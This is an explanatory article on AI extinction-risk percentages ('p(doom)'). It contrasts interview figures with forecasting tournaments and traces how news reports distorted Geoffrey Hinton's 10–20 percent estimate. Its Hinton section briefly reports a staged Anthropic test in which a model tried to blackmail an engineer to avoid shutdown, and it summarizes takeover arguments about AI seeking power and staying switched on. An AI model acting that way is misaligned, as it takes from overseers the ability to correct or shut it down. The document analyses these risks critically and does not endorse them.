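# AI risk percentages given in interviews by pioneers and company leaders, and their use as expert estimates

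## What makes a risk figure a formal estimate

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term seems to have first appeared in 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and forecasting, and for years it was mostly shorthand among the forum's readers and AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, began to warn publicly about where AI might lead. Interviewers started asking people in the field for their p(doom). Many gave a number, and reporters, campaigners and legislators have since repeated these numbers as expert estimates.

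A 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity can only express a degree of belief, because there are no past cases to count, as there are for plane crashes. It means the speaker thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Such beliefs must be consistent: extinction cannot be more likely than a wider class of catastrophes that includes it, or more likely by 2030 than by 2050. But a person can follow these rules and still have no good reason to choose 10 percent over 1 or 40.

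People also use the word "doom" to mean different things. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. One person can give very different numbers for different outcomes. In 2023 Paul Christiano, later head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave about a 50 percent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20 percent chance of takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, lists him at about 50 percent.

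### Five questions to ask of any figure

An offhand figure is a percentage that someone gives in conversation, in an interview or in a short post, without a written method. A formal estimate is a probability for a defined event by a stated date, published with its method so that others can check or repeat it. Many figures fall between the two. To place them, it helps to ask which event the figure refers to, over what period, and on what condition, as well as how the speaker reached it and how anyone could check it.

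The choice of event alone can change a risk estimate by several orders of magnitude. In a 2026 MIT study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Such outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, and the collapse of democratic norms could also qualify. In 2022, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) gave a median estimate of 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, that AI would cause human extinction by 2030. The two groups did not necessarily disagree, since $100 billion in damage is far less severe than extinction.

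The event a figure refers to can also change when others repeat the figure. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported this as a 25 percent chance of human extinction. The mistake is easy to make, since even an institute that specializes in exact forecasting questions made it.

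The horizon matters because risk accumulates. Suppose that the danger is the same every year, with probability r. Humanity then gets through n years with probability (1 − r)^n, and the total risk p over the whole period is one minus that. Solving for the yearly risk gives:

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

Two people who both answer "10 percent" may disagree widely about the risk if they have different periods in mind. Ten percent over 30 years comes to 1 − 0.9^(1/30), or about 0.35 percent a year, while 10 percent over 10 years comes to about 1.05 percent a year, three times as much. At 1.05 percent a year, the risk over 30 years would be 27 percent. An interviewer can't detect this difference without asking about the period.

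A careless paraphrase can also distort a risk figure. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was more than 10 percent "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026) quotes him correctly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, but a few lines later paraphrases the claim as AI destroying humanity "by 2030". The shorter period raises the implied yearly risk to about 2.4 percent.

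Hardly anyone thinks the danger is the same every year, because most arguments tie it to the arrival of AI much more capable than today's. A forecast that assumes such AI will arrive is therefore different from one that doesn't. After the 2022 forecasts, the organizers asked the participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labor. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 percent to 6 percent. Quoting the 6 percent without the condition therefore triples the experts' forecast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents to a much-quoted 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of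 an "extremely bad" outcome. That figure is also conditional, because respondents were asked to suppose that AI able to outperform humans at every task already existed.

Methods range from gut feeling to pages of argument. Bengio's 20 percent, from 2023, lies near the informal end, though he did name some of its ingredients: an even chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith went much further. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, sets out the first four steps of his calculation, each conditional on the ones before:

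- by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and understand their situation well enough to be dangerous (65 percent);
- strong incentives exist to build and deploy them (80 percent);
- systems that do not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do (40 percent);
- some deployed systems seek power with high-impact results, such as a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).

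Multiplying these gives about 14 percent. Each input is still Carlsmith's own judgment, but a reader who finds the 40 percent too high can replace it with 20 and get about 7, which isn't possible with a number given on a podcast without a breakdown.

Asking how someone reached a figure should also establish whether they adjusted it for other people's opinions. A view based only on the speaker's own reasoning can differ widely from the adjusted one, which is how Hinton's estimate can appear as 10 to 20 percent in one place and about 50 percent in another. When a figure combines several people's answers, the method of combining them also matters. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the answers to one question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century had a mean of 14.4 percent and a median of 5 percent.

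### Why extinction forecasts cannot be scored in the ordinary way

Checking is the hardest of the five. The economist Tim Harford recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades studying how badly expert predictions turn out, had a remedy for vague forecasts. He tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. After the deadline the forecaster gets a score, commonly the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest only when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe, and over many questions the scores separate good forecasters from bad ones.

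This scoring method doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to calculate the score or care about it. A forecast can be scored only if humanity survives, and the score is then p², where p is the reported probability of extinction. Forecasters can minimize that score by reporting zero, whatever they believe. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the worry that this pulls forecasts downward, since no one can collect a prize after extinction.

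Humanity's survival is weak evidence about which risk forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction in the next ten years, another gives 1 percent, and an onlooker trusts them equally. If humanity survives the decade, the onlooker's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50 percent to about 48 percent, because both forecasters expected survival, with 90 and 99 percent confidence.

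Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Organizers randomly assign accurate forecasters to separate teams and ask each team to predict the median of the other team's judgments. Organizers can score the predictions within days, even for a question about the year 2100. The hope is that a team that expects the other to think carefully will do best by thinking carefully itself and reporting what it finds, if the rules discourage collusion and lazy guessing. Karger and colleagues treat the result as a silver standard, with observed accuracy as the gold standard, and concede that the method measures agreement with other people, who may share the same errors.

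### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June through October 2022 and had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, in another post written with the institute, says these were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from several fields of catastrophic risk.

Participants worked in four stages, beginning with forecasts they submitted alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online groups, and later the two groups met and tried to persuade each other. Each team wrote up the arguments behind its members' forecasts. The tournament awarded prizes for good written reasons and used reciprocal scoring for questions that reached beyond 2030. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours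 on the tournament. The report uses the tournament as its gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe but warns that this does not make the forecasts correct.

The AI questions used exact definitions. A catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant AI wiping out the species or cutting the population below 5,000. The table gives the medians Hadshar reports for the 88 superforecasters and roughly 30 AI experts who answered.

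| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

According to Shendruk, specialists in existential risk generally, rather than AI, were the most worried group, with a median estimate of 4.75 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100. The yearly formula makes these medians comparable with figures from interviews. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the AI experts' 3 percent is about 0.04 percent a year. Hubinger's 10 percent in a decade is about 27 times as high per year.

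*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that superforecasters and experts still disagreed after four months of discussion, and that neither group had moved much, even with money offered for persuasive arguments. Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict other people's forecasts, did not settle whose forecasts deserved more trust. The participants who scored best gave lower risks, and superforecasters scored better than experts. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and Hadshar allows that it may reflect a small social circle whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

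When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening so early, and experts 8.6 percent. Experts came closer on that question, but across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' short-run accuracy had practically no correlation with their views of the long-run risks.

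The choice of participants and the wording of questions raise further doubts. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI extinction is a standard concern, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In a parallel survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the organizers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a staff member said the size of this effect was surprising but guessed that it was weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to such questions. This guess is plausible, but nobody had tested the effect on them.

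### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the same institute, with Tetlock again involved, launched a forecasting exercise that uses AI models as the forecasters. The Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of general capability, one from each model family. The first four were GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published figure is the median of the four.

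On September 10, 2026, the median forecasts for a global catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, with AI as the proximate cause, were 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The formula converts these to a yearly risk of about 0.1 percent up to 2030, nearly 0.3 percent over the following two decades, and about half that after 2050. Because the yearly risk changes over time, a constant rate describes these forecasts poorly, though it can serve as a unit of comparison.

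AIRO also includes questions on graded losses from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. They use a series of rising thresholds, each of which can be reached through deaths, illness or economic damage; one is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. The lower thresholds are interesting because, as Harford points out, people can observe smaller losses of money or life, and these might tell us something about the larger ones. If the models' forecasts of small disasters are repeatedly wrong, that will show within a few years, and it would be a reason to discount their figures for large ones. Accurate forecasts of small disasters would be more ambiguous evidence, since the causes of a costly cyberattack may have little to do with the causes of extinction.

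Both exercises still rest on judgment. In the tournament, people wrote down what they believed after long discussion. In AIRO, models give their estimates after an automated search, and these estimates also differ. For a catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5 percent. A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked human experts a similar question, and they gave 2 percent, a third of the models' median. The institute argues that the models' estimates deserve attention because one model matched superforecasters on its benchmark of forecasting questions in July 2026. However, the benchmark can only score forecasts on questions whose answers are known, so it can't yet check estimates of a catastrophe by 2050.

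Equations do not remove the judgment either. *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks the risk into several factors and then picks values that reproduce the published opinions of well-known people, which Growiec and Prettner openly call "guesstimates". What the two forecasting exercises add is a fixed event, a date and a record of how the number came about, so that a critic can find the weak step and another group can run the thing again. Formality in this sense comes in degrees, and Carlsmith's multiplication has a good deal of it without any tournament. The best-known public figures have much less:

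- Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and former Google researcher, 2024: 10 to 20 percent.
- Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, 2024 to 2026: usually 10 to 20 percent.
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, September 2025: 25 percent.
- Evan Hubinger, alignment researcher at Anthropic, September 2026: more than 10 percent within a decade.
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia: zero.

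## How Geoffrey Hinton arrived at 10 to 20 percent

Geoffrey Hinton spent about 50 years working on neural networks, programs that learn by changing the strengths of the connections between many simple units. In 1986 he helped popularize backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce the error. Developers still train language models this way. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He also supervised the doctorate of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI (McAleese, 2024, *Geoffrey Hinton on the Past, Present, and Future of AI*). Few people know more about how these systems learn, but no one can work out from that knowledge how likely they are to end humanity, and Hinton himself has called his figure a guess.

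### From "not inconceivable" to a number

For most of his career, Hinton believed that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain, and that machines smarter than people were a long way off. He explained what changed his mind in an interview transcribed by Digital Watch, *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Early in 2023, he was trying to work out how analog hardware could run a language model on 30 watts instead of megawatts. He concluded that digital computers had an advantage the brain could never match, because many identical copies of a model can train on different data and then merge what they have learned, whereas people have to pass on their knowledge in sentences. He left Google that spring, partly because he was 75 and planned to retire anyway, and partly to speak freely about the danger.

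At first Hinton wouldn't give a specific number. In an interview that CBS published on March 25, 2023, Brook Silva-Braga asked him for the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity" and told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton put them between 0 and 100 percent, laughed, and added that it was "not inconceivable". He was no more exact in early May, when he told Reuters that he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk", as Fortune (2023) reported. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he said that nobody really knew what would happen and that he was "just sounding the alarm".

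It isn't clear when Hinton first said 10 percent, but he was giving a range by June 27, 2024, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a question-and-answer session with him. He was discussing the existential threat from AI, which McAleese takes to mean human extinction, and he set no date. He said he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent but didn't give that figure because other people thought it was lower. He put a plausible figure at "sort of 10 to 20%" after taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know". McAleese quotes a slightly different passage, in which Hinton calls himself "slightly depressive" and starts from "we haven't got a clue, so 50% is a good number".

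Two weeks before the METR session, Hinton also gave a 50 percent chance that AI would become more intelligent than people within 20 years (BNN Bloomberg, *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*, 2024). If AI has to become smarter than people before it can overpower them, the risk over those 20 years can't be more than 50 percent. Hinton's own view must therefore cover a longer period or assume that AI becomes smarter than people. His lower range of 10 to 20 percent is ambiguous in the same way. If it is the total risk over 20 years, the risk if AI does become smarter than people in that time is 20 to 40 percent.

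He repeated the range on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 and at least three more times in 2025. In April he told CBS that AI systems had a 10 to 20 percent chance of taking over. He said he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Elon Musk about this, and called the estimate a "wild guess". Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* includes the "wild guess" remark, but CBS News' own article, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, omits it. In June he told Steven Bartlett, the host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, that he often gave a 10 to 20 percent chance "they'll wipe us out", according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025).

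At the AI for Good summit in July, Thompson suggested the number to Hinton. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he asked whether Hinton put the risk of "something catastrophic" in the next 20 years at about 20 percent. Hinton replied, "More or less, yes," adding that such numbers were "all just gut feelings" and that there was no really good way to estimate them. Hinton had been comparing AI to a cute tiger cub that will grow up, and the two then agreed that 20 percent was the chance of the tiger devouring everyone.

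| Interview | Event | Period | Figure | Hinton's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS, March 2023 | AI wiping out humanity | None | 0 to 100% | "Not inconceivable" |
| METR, June 2024 | The existential threat | None | Own view above 50%, adjusted view 10 to 20% | Allows for others' opinions |
| CBS, April 2025 | AI taking over | None | 10 to 20% | "Wild guess" |
| *The Diary of a CEO*, June 2025 | AI wiping people out | None | 10 to 20% | "Just gut" |
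| AI for Good, July 2025 | A catastrophe, then everyone's death | 20 years | About 20% | "Gut feelings" |

Only the last of these figures has a deadline, so only that one can be converted to a yearly risk, of about 1.1 percent. Hinton also gives the same range for two different events, AI takeover and human extinction. Extinction should be less likely, because AI systems could take control and leave people alive, at least for a time; in 2023 he thought they might "keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running". The range is wide enough to allow for this, since he could believe in a 20 percent chance of takeover and a 10 percent chance of extinction, but he hasn't drawn the distinction in any of these interviews.

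### Why he expects AI to seek control

Hinton has made much the same argument since 2023. Put in order, it runs:

1. AI will probably become more intelligent than people.
2. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.
3. AI systems with goals will discover that gaining control helps to achieve them.
4. Nobody has experience of this situation, so the chance of a takeover is very likely above 1 percent and below 99.
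5. The chance is about 10 to 20 percent.

His case that AI will overtake people depends on the advantage of identical copies and on what language models can already do. According to McAleese, Hinton estimates that GPT-4 had about 1 trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet knew thousands of times more facts than any person. LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta, has long disagreed, and Hinton says LeCun thinks a cat is more intelligent than these models. At the 2025 summit, Thompson told Hinton of LeCun's objections that language models have no model of the world, learn mostly from text and can't plan. He also cited a paper by Apple researchers, which found that reasoning models failed when logic problems became hard enough. Hinton answered that a person who gives up on a very hard problem can still reason, just not very well, and that AI was improving in every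 area LeCun had named.

Later that month, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which supports Hinton on this point. But he has sometimes predicted progress too early. In 2016 he predicted that by 2021 AI would be much better than clinicians at interpreting medical images, and he has since said that he was wrong by about a factor of three.

The claim about control is less secure. In the BBC interview, as ZME Science quotes it, Hinton asked how many examples anyone knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. His usual example is a baby, which can get its mother to bring food and attention because, he says, evolution specifically produced the bond between them. But he is comparing AI with living things, which got their own drives from evolution. People build AI systems and choose what to train them on, which is roughly why LeCun expects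 them to stay obedient.

Hinton's own hopeful scenario is also an exception to the rule. He imagines a dumb chief executive whose brilliant assistant makes most of the decisions and is happy to serve. Something like this happens in companies, but the gap in intelligence between two people is small, and the executive can rely on the law and a payroll. If the rule held for AI without exception, a takeover would be almost certain once AI was smarter than people, so anyone who says 10 to 20 percent must already expect a good chance of an exception.

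An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, has to break a large goal into smaller ones. Hinton's example is a traveler going from Switzerland to North America, who first needs to get to an airport. Some subgoals are useful for almost any purpose, and he thinks getting more power is an obvious one. Staying switched on is another, since an agent can't finish anything after someone turns it off. In May 2023 he worried that "sooner or later someone will wire into them" the ability to create subgoals (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

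By July 2025, Hinton could cite a language model that had tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. He said nobody had trained it to do that. Anthropic's researchers had staged the test around an invented company, so it shows that a model can arrive at such a plan, but not how often models would do so in ordinary use. Still, it is a fair reply to the objection, which Thompson attributed to LeCun, that developers would have to design bad intentions into AI.

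Hinton also expects competition among AI systems to make matters worse. He told BNN Bloomberg that if one chatbot is slightly more self-interested than another, it will grab more data centers, become smarter and win, and evolution will have begun. But a chatbot that can grab data centers for itself has already escaped much of human control, so Hinton is assuming part of the takeover he is trying to explain.

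These arguments are reasons to worry, but they don't establish a probability. An agent could try to gain more control and fail, or researchers could learn to build agents that don't try. Unlike Carlsmith, who gave a probability for every step of his argument, Hinton gives one only for his conclusion and for AI becoming smarter than people within 20 years, which he puts at even odds.

### Why not 40 percent?

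Hinton told CBS that the chance of a takeover was very likely above 1 percent and below 99, and that "pretty much all the experts" could agree on that. Some experts disagree, including LeCun, who has given a figure below 0.01 percent. Two months after the CBS interview, Hinton himself told Bartlett that some people put the chance below 1 percent. He described LeCun's position as extreme, along with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. According to VentureBeat, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, has called extinction an overhyped risk that lobbyists could use to get bad regulation passed. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), three of the five experts answered no, though they did not necessarily mean that the chance is below 1 percent.

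The weaker claim that many people in the field see a substantial risk has better support. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a 2022 survey of 738 researchers in which 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. A little over half gave less than 10 percent, so Hinton's adjusted figure is somewhat above the middle of the group.

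Even if everyone accepted the limits of 1 and 99 percent, they wouldn't lead to 10 or 20. The middle of that range is 50 percent, which is also the number Hinton gives when he says that nobody has a clue. This reasoning follows what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which treats outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to favor one over another. The result depends on how the outcomes are divided. McAleese describes two main futures that Hinton has in mind, one in which AI takes over and humanity goes extinct and one in which people learn to live with superintelligent AI. The principle gives each 50 percent. Adding a third, in which AI takes over and keeps people alive, lowers the probability of extinction to 33 percent without any new evidence about AI.

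In June 2025, Hinton told Bartlett that his figure was "just gut" and came from the idea that people are still the ones making these systems and that "we're pretty ingenious". He hopes that enough smart people with enough resources will find a way to build AI that never wants to harm anyone. This is a good reason to go below 50 percent, but it supports 40 percent and 4 percent equally well. Choosing among these figures requires some idea of how long the research will take and whether it will finish before AI overtakes people. Hinton also isn't optimistic about the resources. He has said that companies should devote something like a third of their computing power to safety, and that they devote far less.

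Hinton's appeal to human ingenuity is also hard to reconcile with what he had told METR a year earlier, when his own estimate was above 50 percent and he lowered it to 10 to 20 percent only to account for other people's opinions. His own estimate should already have reflected his view of human ingenuity. He may have become more optimistic in the meantime, or he may have been finding reasons for a range he was used to giving. The second seems more likely, because he had just told Bartlett that he didn't know where between the extremes to put the probability.

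Hinton gives no inputs for his 10 to 20 percent estimate that a listener could correct, though he has given them for another estimate. In the Nobel Prize website's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he jokes about whether he only dreamed of winning. He puts the chance of getting the physics prize at one in two million in reality and one in two in one of his own dreams, and concludes that a dream is a million times more likely. Because he states these inputs, a listener can see that he has left out how rarely people mistake a dream for weeks of waking life.

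### Allowing for other people's opinions

Hinton's explanation to METR at least describes a procedure, which is to start from one's own view and then move toward what others believe. This is often sensible. LeCun, who once worked with Hinton as a postdoctoral researcher, has access to much the same evidence. If LeCun sees almost no danger and Hinton sees a great deal, at least one of them has misjudged it, and it could be Hinton.

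How far to move depends partly on the rule for pooling, that is, for combining several people's probabilities into one. Hinton hasn't named a rule, so what follows is an illustration and not his method. Take three people who give 50 percent, 0.01 percent and 95 percent, which are close to the stated positions of Hinton, LeCun and Yudkowsky. The plain average is:

(50 + 0.01 + 95) / 3 ≈ 48 percent

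Another common rule averages log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50 percent has odds of 1, one of 95 percent has odds of 19, and one of 0.01 percent has odds of 1/9,999. Averaging the logarithms comes to the same thing as multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root:

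(1 × 1/9,999 × 19)^(1/3) ≈ 0.124

Dividing 0.124 by 1.124 converts these odds back into a probability of about 11 percent. The same three opinions thus produce 48 percent or 11 percent, depending on the averaging method. The plain average barely changes if the optimist says 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent. On the log-odds scale, 0.01 percent is about three times as far from 50 percent as 95 percent is, so the optimist has much more influence.

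Hinton may have done something like this in his head, since 11 percent falls inside his range, but the result is very sensitive to the most extreme estimates. In the METR session he put Yudkowsky's confidence at "99.999" percent, a number that *If Anyone Builds It*, the companion site to a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, rejects as an insane degree of confidence. Replacing 95 with 99.999 raises the average of log-odds from 11 to 68 percent, but the plain average only from 48 to 50. If Yudkowsky stays at 95 and the optimist says 1 percent instead of 0.01, averaging log-odds gives 37 percent. A single answer of exactly zero would make the result zero, whatever the others believed.

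Three famous people are also a poor stand-in for everybody Hinton knows. For a rougher sketch with a larger group, suppose that he starts at 50 percent and takes the opinion of everyone else to be 5 percent, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If he gives his own view a weight of w, his adjusted view in percent is:

50w + 5(1 − w)

Hinton would arrive at 15 percent if he gave his own estimate a weight of about 0.22, trusting the others three and a half times as much as himself. With a weight of 0.78, he would arrive at 40 percent. On this account, the choice between 15 and 40 percent depends on how much he defers to his colleagues, not on the arguments about subgoals and control.

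The people Hinton talked to may also have affected his estimate. He has said that in March 2023 he began talking to others who were scared of the existential threat, and that they encouraged him to go public. A researcher who talked mostly to skeptics might have started from the same 50 percent and ended up lower. Estimates from people who influence one another are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates, since they may all repeat one person's argument.

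Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent is the better figure for his overall judgment, but his figure of more than 50 percent is better for pooling many experts' estimates. The lower range already includes other people's opinions, so pooling it with LeCun's estimate would count LeCun's opinion twice. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the "more than 50 percent" and accurately labels it a personal estimate, but leaves out Hinton's reason for not usually giving that number.

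## How news reports changed Hinton's figure

When an interviewer asked Hinton whether he had changed his estimate of the risk that AI would destroy humanity, his answer began with "Not really". Several news outlets then reported, in the last days of 2024, that he had become more worried.

The interview aired on December 27 on *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news program. According to the BBC (2024), that day's guest editor, the former Conservative chancellor Sajid Javid, planned to explore the benefits and risks of AI. The interviewer asked Hinton whether he had changed his view that there was a one in ten chance of an AI apocalypse. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he said. Javid told him his estimate was going up. "If anything," Hinton replied, and added that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

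The Guardian reported the same day that Hinton had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity over the next 30 years. Its report turned a short and rather muddled answer into a new estimate of the chance of extinction within a set period.

### Whether Hinton had raised his estimate

The Guardian had some basis for writing "shortened". A range of 10 to 20 percent is higher than one in ten, and Hinton partly agreed with Javid by saying "If anything". But Hinton had given METR the same range six months earlier, so the interviewer's figure was out of date. Hinton also said in the interview that AI was developing much faster than he had expected, and ZME Science presented this as the reason for the increase. He never connects the two in the remarks the reports quote. A headline saying that Hinton stood by his 10 to 20 percent would have been more accurate, though less newsworthy.

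Other outlets changed Hinton's answer more. Macao News (2024) wrote that he had "upped" his prediction from 10 percent to as much as 20, without saying that 10 percent was still the bottom of his range. *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations* (2024), in Common Dreams, opened by saying he believed the chances were growing, and left out "Not really". The English edition of the Greek news site Protothema quoted him as saying "Not particularly" and then "If anything, yes", probably because someone translated his words into Greek and back. The added "yes" turns a partial concession into full agreement. The newsletter Duo Discover said Hinton had confirmed that the risk was greater than he first thought, then contradicted this in the same sentence by quoting him saying "Not really".

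### Where extinction and thirty years came from

Wylie (2024) quoted the radio interview at length in *Regulations needed to stop AI being used for ‘bad things’*. Hinton said that most experts expected AI smarter than people "within probably the next 20 years", and that there was now a threat that "these things can take control". ZME Science quoted him worrying that more intelligent systems will eventually take control. The remarks quoted in these two reports and in the Guardian's do not mention extinction or 30 years.

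ZME Science says the question was about a "potential AI apocalypse". If the interviewer did ask about the end of humanity, a listener could fairly take Hinton's number as an answer to that. But Hinton's quoted answers are about control, and he never uses the word "apocalypse" in them.

The 30-year period is harder to explain. ZME Science applied it to Hinton's earlier estimate of 10 percent, while Common Dreams applied it to his new range of 10 to 20 percent. The two would probably agree if Hinton had given the period in his answer, so reporters may have carried it over from coverage of his earlier estimate. The period affects the yearly risk, which is 0.35 to 0.74 percent if the new range covers 30 years, and 0.5 to 1.1 percent if it covers the 20 years Hinton mentioned for the arrival of smarter AI. His answer implies no yearly rate if he had no deadline in mind.

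Wylie avoided these problems by leaving out the percentage and leading with Hinton's call for care and regulation. The article therefore doesn't show how likely Hinton thinks a disaster is, but it also doesn't attribute to him a forecast he may never have made.

### The same changes in later coverage

Four changes recur when reporters repeat Hinton's figure:

- AI taking over becomes human extinction.
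- The figure acquires a horizon that Hinton did not give.
- A hedge such as "wild guess" disappears.
- A restatement becomes a revision.

Eleven reports published between April 2025 and December 2026 include examples of each change, as well as several reports that gave the figure correctly. The sample is too small and depends too much on which reports were easy to find to show how common each change is.

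Six of the eleven reports cover Hinton's April 2025 interview with CBS. According to CBS (2025), Brook Silva-Braga recorded it in Toronto earlier that month, and the full version aired on April 26. Hinton said "wild guess" in the same sentence as the number, so reporters who quoted the whole sentence kept the hedge. TechSpot, PPC Land (a digital marketing site) and NDTV's *'Godfather Of AI' Reveals The Odds Of Humanity Being Overrun By Machines* all did this. The word "reveals" in NDTV's headline suggests more than a guess, but the article includes Hinton's description of the number as one. Nolan quoted "wild guess" separately.

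CBS News' own article had already omitted Hinton's hedge. FOX 5 NY's *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity* (2025), which names CBS News as a source, also omits it and says that Hinton "projects" the risk, which suggests that he based the number on some analysis.

Reporters had trimmed Hinton's answers before. After he told Silva-Braga in 2023 that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable", a post titled *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* said that articles often left out the context. Hinton had just been talking about Vladimir Putin's willingness to use autonomous weapons. He went on to say that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't wipe out humanity, but that he worried about a political system in which everybody needed to be sensible. Without this context, his answer sounds as if it were only about the technology, but he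 was also worried about the people in charge of it.

Nolan kept a similar qualification in 2025, reporting that Hinton thought a takeover more likely if the world continued to treat AI as a race for profit. No other report on the CBS interview comes as close to making the figure conditional. The qualification matters for policy because it implies that governments could lower the risk.

All six reports on the CBS interview apply Hinton's percentage to AI taking control. TechSpot also mentions his fear of an extinction-level event, but in a separate paragraph and without a percentage. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Sounds Alarm on Trump’s ‘Crazy’ Tech Strategy*, which covers a CNN interview in December 2025, also refers to AI taking over the world. But between these reports, Snoswell and colleagues introduced their survey of five experts by saying that Hinton gave a 10 to 20 percent chance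 of extinction within three decades.

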